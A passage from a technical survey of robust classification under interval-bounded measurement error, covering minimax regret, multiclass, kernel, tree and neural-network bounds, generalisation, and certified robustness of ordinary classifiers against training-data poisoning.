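| w = 0, pessimistic rule | 5.55 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| w = 0.56, a compromise | 3.84 | 4.73 | 5.78 |
| w = 1.10, recorded values | 3.07 | 4.50 | 6.38 |
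| w = 1.65, optimistic rule | 2.86 | 4.71 | 7.30 |

The pessimistic rule does not use the gene at all. It does 0.23 better than the compromise in the worst case, but 1.71 worse in the best case.

Minimax regret takes such missed opportunities into account. A classifier's regret on a data set is its loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could have on that data set, and minimax regret minimises the largest regret over all data sets within the boxes. (Kurtz and van Parys's version in the previous section compared sizes of the uncertainty set, not individual data sets.) On the least favourable data set, w = 0 has no regret, because no classifier does better there. On the most favourable one, its regret is 5.55 − 2.86, or about 2.68. For w = 1.10, the regrets on the same two data sets are 0.84 and 0.20.

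Regret suits a user who will later be judged against what was achievable, but it is harder to compute. Although the objective stays convex in w and b, the best achievable loss depends on all the points together, so one can no longer find the worst data set by moving each point separately to its worst corner.

Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026), in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, postpone the choice between optimism and pessimism by minimising a lower and an upper assessment of the loss as two separate objectives. This gives a curve of classifiers, the Pareto front, on which neither assessment can improve without the other getting worse. They then pick the classifier at the knee, where the curve bends most sharply. In the example, the front runs from w = 0 to w = 1.65 and includes all four classifiers in the table. The trade-off between best and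 worst case changes gradually along this front, so there is no obvious knee and the user still has to choose a classifier.

In the experiments of Giovannelli and colleagues, the interval runs from the average of the smallest training losses to the average of the largest, and doesn't represent measurement error. On an income data set and a credit data set, the knee classifier's loss varied less than an ordinary classifier's across 30 test sets with altered class proportions. But they scored each classifier with its own loss function, so the variances are not directly comparable.

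### Restricting the adversary to plausible values

Another way to reduce pessimism is to keep the worst case but rule out data that could not occur. Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, study this in regression, with exact features and an interval for the output. With absolute loss, the worst-case loss over an interval is the distance from the prediction to the midpoint plus the half-width. The half-width doesn't depend on the prediction, so minimizing this loss is the same as training on midpoints.

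Pukdee and colleagues then restrict the adversary to outputs that could come from a function in the model class that passes through all the intervals. If the function is smooth, neighbouring intervals constrain each other. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and one point has the interval from 0 to 10. A neighbour at distance 1 with the interval from 4 to 5 narrows that range to between 3 and 6. They prove that for any constant, there is a problem in which the restricted rule makes no error and the unrestricted rule's error exceeds the constant. The proof assumes that the true function belongs to the model class.

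The restricted problem has no closed form, so they fit several functions to the intervals and train against the worst of them or their average. In their experiments, these methods and an optimistic rule, which penalises only predictions outside the interval, generally did best when the true value was placed at random within the interval. When the true values lay near the centre, the plain worst-case method did best. The optimistic rule is easier to use well here than with uncertain features, because widening an output interval does not lead the model to favour a noisy input.

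For features, the analogous step is to add known relations between the errors to the box. Suppose the intervals for two genes have half-widths of 1, but their errors never differ by more than 0.2 because the errors share a source. For w = (1, −1) the allowance drops from 2 to 0.2, while for w = (1, 1) it remains 2. Any such set with flat faces still leads to a linear programme. Chen and colleagues list the conversion, in which the largest value of aᵀu over errors u satisfying Fu ≤ g equals the smallest value of gᵀλ subject to Fᵀλ = a and λ ≥ 0.

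### Which noise suits which rule

| What one can assume about the errors | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the bounds, or a common cause that may push the classes together | Worst case over all the boxes |
| Neutral and independent between points, and only the total loss matters | Norm penalty with a coefficient based on the total disturbance |
| Large in only a few features of each point | Budget Γ |
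| Mean zero and independent between features | Hoeffding allowance, or Bernstein if the means or variances are known |
| Tied together by known relations | Worst case over the part of the box that satisfies them |
| Due to rounding or detection limits that have nothing to do with the class, with many points and few features | Optimistic rule |

Minimax regret and the two-objective approach are missing from the table because they reflect what the user wants, not what the noise is like.

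Gene expression data do not fit any of the rows exactly, because part of the error is shared across a batch and part is specific to each measurement. Each part can have its own allowance, worst-case for the shared error and Hoeffding's for the independent error. If every half-width is 1, with 0.2 due to shared causes and 0.8 to independent noise, 100 genes with equal weights need 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the shared part and 0.8 × 24.5 = 19.6 for the independent part. The total of 39.6 is well below the plain box's 100, and unlike Hoeffding's 24.5, it still covers a batch effect that moves every gene in the harmful direction.

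## What changes when the classifier is not linear?

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst point in a box has a closed form and training is a convex problem. Other classifiers lose one or both of these advantages. A kernel classifier has a curved boundary, a decision tree applies a series of tests, each on a single feature, and a neural network combines many simple units in layers. A linear classifier also needs new formulas when there are more than two classes.

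| Classifier | Largest loss within a box | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, several classes, hinge loss | Exact | Convex |
| Linear, several classes, softmax loss | Exact for three classes, in practice an upper bound for many | Convex |
| Kernel | Upper bound, or an approximation from samples | Convex |
| Single decision tree | Exact | Not convex |
| Many trees combined | Exact by a search that can take very long, otherwise an upper bound | Not convex |
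| Neural network | Exact for small networks, otherwise an upper bound | Not convex |

### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score w_kᵀx + b_k. A point of class j is safe from class k as long as

m_k = (w_j − w_k)ᵀx + b_j − b_k

is positive. This difference is itself a linear score with weights w_j − w_k, so noise inside the box can lower it by at most ρσᵀ|w_j − w_k|. Only differences between the weight vectors matter. If w_j = (2, 1), w_k = (2, −1) and both half-widths are 1, noise in feature 1 raises both scores equally, and the allowance at ρ = 1 is 2.

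A common multiclass hinge loss is the largest of max(0, 1 − m_k) over the rival classes k. Its worst case in the box is

max over k ≠ j of max(0, 1 − m_k + ρσᵀ|w_j − w_k|).

This is exact because the two maxima can be taken in either order, so one can pick the rival first and then the point that favours it most. The formula is convex in the weights, and training is a linear programme. The programme needs an extra variable for each combination of a feature and a pair of classes, or 385,425 extra variables for ten classes and the 8,565 genes of the rat data.

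Losses that sum over the rival classes are harder to handle. Suppose a single feature has the value 0 ± 1, the true class has weight 0 and constant 1, and two rivals have weights 1 and −1 and constant 0. If z is the feature's true value, the margins are 1 − z and 1 + z. Each margin can fall to 0, but at opposite ends of the interval. The sum of the two hinge terms is therefore at most 1, whereas adding their separate worst cases gives 2. An exact formula exists here too, but it has one linear expression for every set of rivals, which means 512 expressions per data point when there are ten classes.

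The softmax loss is the multiclass version of the logistic loss:

log(1 + Σ e^(−m_k)), summed over the rivals k.

Putting the lowest value of each m_k into this formula gives a convex upper bound. In the example the bound is log 3, or 1.10, while the true worst case is 0.76. The bound can exceed the true worst case by at most log(K − 1), which is zero for two classes, 0.69 for three and 2.20 for ten. The exact worst case is also convex in the weights, but finding it requires checking corners. With three classes the loss depends on the point only through two margins, and the box's possible pairs of margins form a polygon with at most 2n corners. For the rat data that means checking 17,130 corners per compound, which is feasible, but with ten classes the number can reach about 10²⁷.

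Many people avoid these formulas by training one classifier per class against all the others, as Maggioni and Spinelli (2023) do in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*. If all these classifiers are right throughout a point's box, only the true class has a positive score there, so it wins. But this requirement can be needlessly strict. For the weights (2, 1) and (2, −1) above, the two separate allowances are 3 each, 6 in total, although noise can change the difference between the scores by only 2.

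### Kernels

A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two points. It equals the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), where φ maps each point into a feature space with more dimensions, sometimes infinitely many. A linear classifier in the feature space has a curved boundary in the original one. Its score is

f(x) = Σⱼ yⱼuⱼk(xⱼ, x) + b,

with a weight uⱼ for each training point, so nobody has to compute φ itself.

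A box does not remain a box under φ. Take φ(x) = (x, x²) and let x lie between −1 and 1. The possible images form an arc of a parabola, and the smallest box around this arc also contains points that no x maps to, such as (−1, 0). The lowest value of the score 2x + x² is −1 on the arc but −2 in the surrounding box. With other kernels, the worst x may lie inside the original box rather than at a corner, where the box comes closest to a training point of the opposite class.

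The usual remedy is to replace the box with a ball in feature space. Xu and colleagues bound how far φ(x) can move when x moves, using

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖² = k(z, z) + k(x, x) − 2k(x, z).

For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2α²)), where α sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, the farthest points of the box are its corners, at distance r = ρ‖σ‖. The ball then needs the radius

δ = √(2 − 2 exp(−r²/(2α²))).

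Trafalis and Gilbert (2006), in *Robust classification and regression using support vector machines*, showed that training with bounded disturbances of the inputs leads to linear or second-order cone programmes. Their non-linear version covers only the Gaussian kernel, according to Maggioni and Spinelli, who add polynomial kernels and a range of shapes for the uncertainty set around each input, including boxes. For the kernel (xᵀx′)², an input error of up to r gives a radius of 2r‖x‖ + r² in feature space, so the same measurement error has a larger effect on points farther from the origin. Santosa and Trafalis, in *Robust multiclass kernel-based classifiers*, developed two methods for more than two classes that assume each data point lies within a sphere.

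Maggioni and Spinelli require

yᵢf(xᵢ) − δᵢ Σⱼ √k(xⱼ, xⱼ) |uⱼ| ≥ 1 − eᵢ for every i.

This gives a linear programme if the penalty is on the sum or the maximum of the |uⱼ|, and a second-order cone programme if it is on their squares. They call the result equivalent to the original robust problem, but their proof only bounds the worst case from above. The bound is loose because the ball contains points that are not the image of any input, and because the sum over j can be much larger than the length of w in feature space.

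Xu and colleagues stated in an appendix that the feature-space ball gives the exact worst case for kernels like the Gaussian. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, refuted this with a simple example, but Xu and colleagues' other results still hold. If w is φ(x), no input can score higher than 1, because every image has length 1, yet the feature-space ball contains points that score 1 + δ. For a positive point, the downward error matters. The lowest true score in a ball of radius r around x is 1 − δ²/2, whereas the feature-space ball allows 1 − δ. At δ = 0.5 these are 0.875 and 0.5.

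The looseness of the bound can make the classifier useless. Suppose all points have the same δ, and let S be the sum of the |uⱼ|. Gaussian kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so the scores of a positive and a negative point differ by at most S, while their two allowances add up to 2δS. Once δ reaches ½, the allowances are at least as large as any difference in scores, and the best choice is to set all the weights to zero. This happens when the corners of the box are about 0.52α from its centre. Using the true length of w instead of the sum raises that distance to 0.76α, but requires solving a cone programme. A Gaussian kernel could easily separate two points 10α apart whose boxes reach a distance α from their centres, but neither version of the bound allows it.

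Sometimes there are no explicit features. Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Robust Classification Under Uncertainty in Kernel Matrices*, classify proteins by the positions of their atoms, which X-ray measurements determine only to within a box. A separate program aligns two proteins before the kernel compares them. For one pair, the recorded positions gave a kernel value of 1.36, and random positions within the boxes gave values from 1.15 to 1.50. More than 60% of the kernel values for pairs of recorded structures in that protein family fell within the same range, so measurement error could shift the kernel value by as much as many of the differences between proteins.

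Their solution is to make the matrix of kernel values uncertain. They draw one random position from every box, compute the whole kernel matrix K₁, and repeat this L times. The uncertainty set consists of all matrices

K̄ + η₁K₁ + … + η_L K_L, with η₁, …, η_L ≥ 0 and √(η₁² + … + η_L²) ≤ κ,

where K̄ is the matrix for the recorded data. Every matrix in the set is a valid kernel matrix. An earlier model by some of the same researchers had treated the errors in the entries as independent, which could produce invalid matrices and a non-convex training problem.

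The training problem is now convex. For given weights a on the training points, let qₗ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼyᵢyⱼ(Kₗ)ᵢⱼ, which is never negative. The worst η adds κ√(q₁² + … + q_L²) to the corresponding quantity for K̄, so training becomes a second-order cone programme. Ben-Tal and colleagues also give a gradient method whose error after T steps shrinks like 1/T².

The maximum is exact for this set, but the set only approximates the boxes. For the protein pair, it contains no value below 1.36, although sampling found values down to 1.15. (Allowing negative η would admit lower values without changing the classifier, but it would still add or subtract whole matrices, so errors in single pairs could not vary freely.) Random sampling also rarely comes near the worst corner. With 20 features, the chance that a uniform draw puts every feature within a tenth of a half-width of its harmful end is about 10⁻²⁶.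 The method therefore works with any kernel but loses the guarantee for the boxes.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each split, sends the point left or right, and assigns the label of the leaf the point reaches. A box can reach both branches of a split. If values below b go left, the box reaches the left branch when the lower end of its interval for that feature is below b, and the right branch when the upper end is at least b.

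The compound at (1.1, −0.4) has half-widths (0.3, 0.1) and label +1. Suppose the tree first tests whether gene 1 is below 1. If not, it assigns +1. If so, it tests whether gene 2 is below −0.45 and assigns +1 if it is and −1 otherwise. At ρ = 1, gene 1 runs from 0.8 to 1.4 and gene 2 from −0.5 to −0.3, so the box reaches all three leaves, including the one that wrongly assigns −1. The breakdown factor is only ⅓, where the interval for gene 1 first touches the threshold of 1.

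In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) count a training point as an error if any leaf that its box reaches has the wrong label. This count is exact because each leaf's region is also a product of intervals, and it meets the box when the intervals overlap in every feature. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show that checking one tree takes time proportional to its size.

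Training is the hard part, because the number of errors jumps as a threshold passes the end of an interval and is flat in between, and the choice of feature at each split is discrete. Even with exact data, finding the best tree is NP-complete. Vos and Verwer write robust training as a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Binary variables record which feature each split uses, whether each box can go left, and whether it can go right. Another variable for each point must equal 1 if the point's box can reach a wrong leaf. These constraints replace the adversary's maximisation, so the solver only has to minimise. Vos and Verwer could prove optimality on most of their data sets only for trees with two levels of splits, and on some for trees with up to four.

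Heuristics choose one split at a time, so they can fail badly when positive points occupy two opposite quadrants and negative points occupy the other two. No first split looks useful in that case, even though two levels of splits separate the classes. Heuristics do much better on ordinary data. Where the optimum was known, the fast heuristic GROOT reached at least 92% of the best possible worst-case training accuracy in all cases but one, where it reached about 87%.

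Bertsimas and colleagues use a stricter model. They assign each training point to one leaf and require its whole uncertainty set to stay there, which leaves a gap of ρ on either side of every threshold. Because each split uses a single feature, the gap is the same whichever norm limits the noise. For boxes, the gap becomes ρσᵢⱼ, and the problem remains a mixed-integer programme.

Bertsimas and colleagues do not allow a split to cut a box that reaches it, even if both sides lead to the same label. Suppose a gene separates 99 compounds perfectly, and the hundredth has a missing value, so its interval covers the gene's full range. Their model cannot use that gene for the first split. Vos and Verwer's method allows the split and counts at most one error for it. The trees that Bertsimas and colleagues permit do have the stated worst-case error, but their restriction may exclude a better tree.

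Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees, which makes even checking a finished classifier hard. Suppose one tree gives −1 for negative values of a feature and +1 otherwise, and a second tree does the reverse. Over an interval from −1 to 1, each tree can reach −1, so adding the separate worst cases gives −2, but the true sum is always 0. Chen and colleagues link leaves from different trees when their regions overlap. If a set has one leaf from each tree and all its leaves are linked to one another, their regions share a point, and the task is to find the most harmful such set. This is NP-complete in general. Their method instead computes bounds that users can tighten for as long as they like, and it ran hundreds of times faster than an exact mixed-integer approach.

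Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how long exact verification of random forests takes. Verification time grew steeply with both the depth and the number of trees, either exponentially or as a high power. The training methods that gave good accuracy for little training time typically produced models that took long to verify.

### Neural networks

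In a common type of neural network, each unit computes a linear score a from the outputs of the previous layer and passes on max(0, a), an operation called ReLU. One layer of such units is enough to make the worst point NP-hard to find. Two units can compute

max(0, zᵢ − zⱼ) + max(0, zⱼ − zᵢ) = |zᵢ − zⱼ|.

Suppose a graph has one feature zᵢ per node, every feature ranges from −1 to 1, and the score is a constant minus the sum of |zᵢ − zⱼ| over all links. The sum is convex, so the score reaches its minimum at a corner, where every feature is −1 or 1. The corner divides the nodes into two groups, and each link between the groups lowers the score by 2. Finding the worst point, where the score is lowest, therefore means finding the division with the most links between groups, which is the max-cut problem.

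Interval bound propagation replaces the search with a cheap bound. It computes an interval for every unit in one layer, then uses these intervals as the box for the next. Take the same compound at ρ = 1 and two units:

| Unit | Score at the centre | Interval of the score | Interval after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = z₁ − z₂ − 1.5 | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| a₂ = z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |

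Both scores are linear in the features, so each interval is the centre plus or minus the allowance, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. These intervals are exact. Let the network's final score be h₂ − h₁ + 0.1, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs after ReLU. The final score is 0.3 at the centre. Its lowest possible value within these intervals is 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3, which suggests that noise could change the class.

The true lowest score is 0.1, because a₂ − a₁ equals 2z₂ + 1 and z₂ is never below −0.5, so h₂ is never smaller than h₁. The intervals give each unit's range but don't show that the two units move together. An exact method can split the box by whether each unit is on or off and solve a linear programme for each of the four combinations. With k units whose intervals cross zero, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations.

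Depth makes the bound worse. Suppose each layer turns (s, t) into (s + t, s − t)/√2, plus constants large enough to keep every unit positive. A second such layer undoes the first, apart from the constants, but each layer multiplies the half-widths of the intervals by √2. After ten layers the half-widths are 32 times what they were at the start, although the true range is no wider.

Training on these bounds minimises the sum of the losses at the lowest margins that the intervals permit. This sum is an upper limit on the worst-case training loss. In the example, the hinge loss is 0.7 at the centre, 0.9 in the true worst case and 1.3 under the bound. For a network with no hidden layer, the sum equals the loss of interval training. With hidden layers, the network that minimises the bound may not minimise the true worst-case loss. Two identical units that cancel each other do not affect the score,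 but they still widen its interval. Training therefore favours networks with little cancellation, even when one with more would resist noise better.

With several classes, it helps to apply the bound to w_j − w_k in the last layer, instead of bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. Then noise that raises both scores cancels, as it does for linear classifiers.

Training is still non-convex, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. For a single unit with input 1, output w₂ max(0, w₁) and label −1, the hinge loss is 1 at (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0) and at (0, 2), but 2 at the midpoint (1, 1).

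Adversarial training instead searches each box for a harmful point during training. The loss at that point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value may only mean that the search missed a more harmful point. As of July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues still describe exact verification as generally possible for decision trees, despite the computation required, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. For those networks, a guarantee over the whole box has to come from an upper bound.

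### When the boxes themselves overlap

If two points with different labels have overlapping boxes, both could lie at the same place, so no classifier, however flexible, can get both right in the worst case. Vos and Verwer find the largest set of such pairs in which no point appears twice (a maximum matching). Any classifier makes at least one worst-case error on each pair in this set. A theorem on matchings implies that removing one suitably chosen point per pair leaves no overlap between the classes, so a classifier of unlimited flexibility makes exactly one error per pair.

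In the example with eight compounds and one gene, the half-widths are 1, and two compounds lie among those of the opposite class. For any ρ below 1, the minimum number of errors is two, which a threshold at zero achieves. Robust logistic regression already drops the gene at ρ = 0.5, because its loss keeps growing for the two misclassified compounds, while an error count does not. At ρ = 1, all the boxes touch at zero and the minimum rises to four, which a classifier that ignores the gene also achieves. In the rat data, two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap for all 8,565 genes, so the minimum is probably zero at moderate ρ.

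## Does robust training protect predictions on new data or against poisoned data?

If the true training points lie in their boxes, the chosen classifier's loss on them is at most the optimal worst-case value. This does not bound its error on new points.

An artificial version of the rat data shows that a strong guarantee on the training data does not ensure accurate predictions on new data. In this version, independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1 replace the gene measurements, and coin tosses decide the 194 labels. The classifier w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_Nx_N)/8,565 then gives the compounds margins of about 1, with the lowest near 0.6, and its ℓ1 norm is about 11. It keeps all 194 on the correct side as long as no value is off by more than about 0.05, and multiplying w by a large enough number brings the worst-case hinge loss to zero, its lowest possible value. The error on new compounds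 is still 50%, because the labels are unrelated to the measurements.

### From training points to new points

When every half-width equals δ, interval training is the same problem as adversarial training of a linear model against an attacker who may change each feature by up to δ (an ℓ∞ perturbation). The two differ only in what the change represents, which is an error in a training record for interval training and an attack on a future input for adversarial training.

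Adversarial training uses the average worst-case loss on the training set to estimate the average loss on new points under attack. The estimate is usually too low, because training picks the classifier to fit that particular sample. Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on the gap, often using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random signs. Each training point gets a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the classifier is chosen to maximise the average of sᵢ times the margin. The Rademacher complexity is the average of that maximum over all random choices of signs.

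With an attacker, every margin falls by δ times the ℓ1 norm of w. (The constant b is left out here.) The quantity to maximise changes by −δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) times the average sign. That average is typically no larger than 1/√N and is negative half the time, so the complexity rises by at most

δL / (2√N),

where L is the largest ℓ1 norm that the class allows. If the class limits the Euclidean length of w to W instead, L can be as large as W√n, and the number of features enters the bound. For the rat data √n is about 93.

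*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proves that this dependence on dimension is unavoidable for linear classifiers unless the ℓ1 norm of w is bounded, and that Rademacher complexity is never smaller under attack than without it. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations in any ℓp norm and identifies when the extra dimension term appears. These results give another reason to combine intervals with an ℓ1 penalty.

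But they don't make the bounds useful for small samples. With probability at least 95%, the error rate under attack is at most the average worst-case hinge loss, plus twice the complexity, plus √(ln 20/(2N)). If no measurement exceeds B in size, the ordinary part of the complexity is at most LB√(2 ln(2n)/N), which is 0.32LB for the rat data. A classifier with zero hinge loss must have LB of at least 1, since no score can exceed LB. The bound is then at least 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

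### What robustness costs in accuracy

For normally distributed features, one can calculate the cost exactly. Let the two classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ, and let every feature vary independently around its class mean with standard deviation 1. The error rate of a classifier with b = 0 under an attack of size δ is

Φ( −(wᵀμ − δ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)) / ‖w‖ ),

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length and Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below −t. Without an attack, the best w is proportional to μ. With one, the best w moves every entry of μ towards zero by δ and drops those smaller than δ. Interval training finds this same direction if it has unlimited data, because among classifiers of equal length the one with the highest average worst-case margin has the lowest expected loss.

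Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a hundred others have means of 0.2. The ordinary classifier uses all of them, while at δ = 0.3 the robust classifier uses only the strong feature. On unperturbed points, the error rate is 0.23% for the ordinary classifier and 2.3% for the robust one. Under attack, the error rates rise to 31% for the ordinary classifier and 4.5% for the robust one.

The harm from robust training depends on how much the features' means differ in size. If all the means are the same size and δ is smaller, the robust w is still proportional to μ, so robust training does no harm. If δ exceeds the size of every mean, all the weights are zero.

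With little data, robustness can improve accuracy even on unperturbed points. Suppose we add 8,464 useless features to the example, for a total of 8,565, and train on 194 points. Choosing the w of length 1 with the largest average margin gives a w proportional to the average of yᵢxᵢ. Its error rate is about 13%, because thousands of useless features get small random weights. Maximising the average worst-case margin at δ = 0.3 removes almost all of these features, and the error rate is about 2.1%. The example has no measurement error, so the gain comes entirely from regularisation.

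### Exact, noisy and attacked test points

The best classifier also depends on how the new points are measured. Suppose two features have class means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their true values vary independently around those means with standard deviation 1. The training data record feature 1 exactly, but feature 2 with an independent normal error of standard deviation √3 (about 1.73). With unlimited training data, ordinary training gives w proportional to (1, 0.25), while interval training with a half-width of √3 on feature 2 gives (1, 0).

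| New points | w = (1, 1) | w = (1, 0.25) | w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured exactly | 7.9% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| Same random error as in training | 18.6% | 13.2% | 15.9% |
| Exact, then an attacker shifts feature 2 by up to 1.73 | 42.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |

Each classifier has the lowest error in one row of the table. Ordinary training does best on new points with the same noise, because its weights already account for that noise. Interval training does best against the attacker. For exact new points, ordinary training gives feature 2 too little weight, and intervals reduce it further. The right correction increases that weight by subtracting the error variance, 3, from the measured variance of feature 2, 4, before computing the weights. Repeated measurements can supply the error variance.

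If a batch effect moves every compound in the new data towards the positive side, it moves the negative ones closer to the boundary, as the attacker would.

### A poisoner moves before the learner

In data poisoning, someone alters the training data to spoil the model. Interval training chooses a classifier and then looks for the data on which it does worst, whereas a poisoner changes the data before the learner trains on them. For the hinge and logistic losses, minimizing over classifiers and maximizing over data gives the same optimal training loss in either order, but a poisoner usually cares about predictions on points outside the training set.

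Interval training still gives some protection. If the poisoner moves no value by more than ρ half-widths, the boxes of scale ρ around the poisoned records contain the clean data. The classifier's loss on the clean data is therefore at most its worst-case loss over those boxes. Training minimizes this worst-case loss, so it cannot exceed the optimal worst-case loss for boxes of scale 2ρ around the clean data, which contain the smaller boxes. In the example with points (3, 1) and (−3, −1), a linear classifier can separate the boxes at any scale below 5. Interval training at ρ = 2.4 therefore classifies both clean points correctly even if a poisoner moves values by up to 2.4 half-widths, because 2ρ is 4.8.

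*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) addresses a separate question, whether poisoning could have changed the prediction for a new point. It considers every model that a given training procedure could produce from data in the boxes. If all these models classify a test point correctly, no poisoning within the boxes could have made the prediction wrong. The certified accuracy is the share of test points that pass this check.

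The set of reachable models is harder to find than the worst-case loss, because checking only the corners of the boxes is not enough. In the example with eight compounds and one gene, ordinary logistic regression gives a weight of 1.10 on the recorded values. At ρ = 0.2, the data set with the worst loss lowers it to 0.75. The largest reachable weight is 1.39, reached when the six correctly classified compounds lie at 0.92 and −0.92, inside their intervals. Moving them to the ends of their intervals, at 1.2 and −1.2, gives only 1.35, because points farther from the boundary have less influence on the weight.

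The models can agree and all make the same mistake, as *Can the Remaining Answers Change the Prediction?* (2026) points out for models fitted to incomplete personal histories. A stricter condition is that one model minimises the training loss for every possible completion of the data. *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs* (2025) notes that such a "certain model" rarely exists, and looks for the smallest set of incomplete examples that must be filled in to obtain one.

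### Carrying the boxes through training

Lorenz and colleagues replace every number in gradient descent, including the weights, with an interval. At each step they compute an interval for the gradient and subtract it from the interval for the weights. The resulting interval always contains the true range of the weights, but it can be far too wide.

A one-weight example shows why. Let the loss be (w − z)²/2, where z lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5. Each step replaces w with w − 0.5(w − z), which simplifies to 0.5w + 0.5z, so the true range of w stays within 0.1 of its centre. Interval arithmetic applied to the first form treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated, so at each step it multiplies the half-width of w by 1.5 and adds 0.05, giving a half-width of 5.7 after ten steps.

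For this reason, Lorenz and colleagues recommend few, small steps. With models trained from scratch, they certified 75% of test points on Two-Moons, an artificial data set of two interleaved half circles, and 60% on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. The permitted changes were tiny (0.001 and 0.0001 per feature, respectively) and applied to both training and test points.

In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) instead compute the exact range of every weight after each step. They write the step as equations in which data and weights multiply each other, with yes-or-no variables for the kinks in the network and the loss, and a solver finds the smallest and largest value of each weight. In the one-weight example, this would keep the half-width below 0.1. With several weights, the ranges are still somewhat too wide, because the method does not record between steps which combinations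 of weights can occur together.

| Data set | Largest change per feature | Certified accuracy, plain intervals | Certified accuracy, exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris flowers, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

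These are changes to the training data only. Exact steps make little difference for tiny changes and a large difference for bigger ones, but they take a lot of computation. For a change of 0.1, raising the number of examples per step from 10 to 100 increased the number of branches the solver searched in the first two steps from 36 to 174,552.

The method also handles missing values without the serious drawbacks they cause in interval training. In a health survey of 714 older adults, Lorenz and colleagues let every missing answer in the training data take any valid value. For 95.8% of the test cases, no choice of answers could change the prediction. However, accuracy was poor, at 56.3%, even when they took the recorded data as correct.

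Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) assume that a poisoner can alter at most n examples in each training step (*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*). To bound the gradient for each weight, they add up the n largest effects that altered examples could have on it. These bounds are quick to compute but loose, because the n worst examples for one weight are rarely the worst for another. Training with them typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

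In one test they trained a classifier of retinal scans to recognize a new class of disease, using 6,000 images per step, half of them from the new class. When a poisoner could change the features of about 500 images per step by 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before the new training. A poisoner who could change only labels had to alter about 600 images per step to have the same effect. For wrong labels on handwritten digits, the method never beat an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) treats poisoning, the removal of training examples on request and the privacy of predictions in one framework, and adds tighter bounds from mixed-integer programming.

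Zonotopes keep some of the information that intervals lose. A zonotope writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. In the one-weight example, z becomes 1 + 0.1e, and w is 0.5 + 0.05e after the first step. Both contain the same e, so the noise partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. However, products of noise terms make exact expressions for the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, replace the products with new noise terms and merge terms to limit their number. Their method guarantees a stable final range for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared length of w, but it does not cover classification.

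Zhu and colleagues tested their method on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the medical charges of 1,338 people. They counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the range of outcomes for the cars, or 0.8% for the charges. With wide intervals for the training outcomes, their method could still certify every prediction as robust in cases where an earlier interval method failed on most. Uncertainty in the features left fewer predictions robust than a similar amount of uncertainty in the outcomes.

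A stronger penalty also made more predictions robust. The same effect holds for classifiers that minimise the average hinge or logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Let w be the solution for clean data and w′ the solution after a poisoner changes every feature by up to δ. Then

λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ δ( |w₁| + … + |wₙ| + |w′₁| + … + |w′ₙ| ).

On either data set, replacing the best classifier with the other data set's best classifier raises the objective by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². Changing the data changes a classifier's objective by at most that classifier's allowance, so adding the inequalities for the two data sets gives the result. A large λ therefore keeps the reachable classifiers close together, though it may also make them less accurate.

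### Encoding the trained model

A trained support vector machine with a squared-length penalty can be described by its optimality conditions, without following the training steps. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) encode these conditions in a mixed-integer linear programme in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Each labelled point has a weight in the dual problem, and two yes-or-no variables record whether that weight is zero, at its upper limit or in between. The solver looks for poisoned data that would reverse a given prediction. If it proves that none exist, the prediction is safe.

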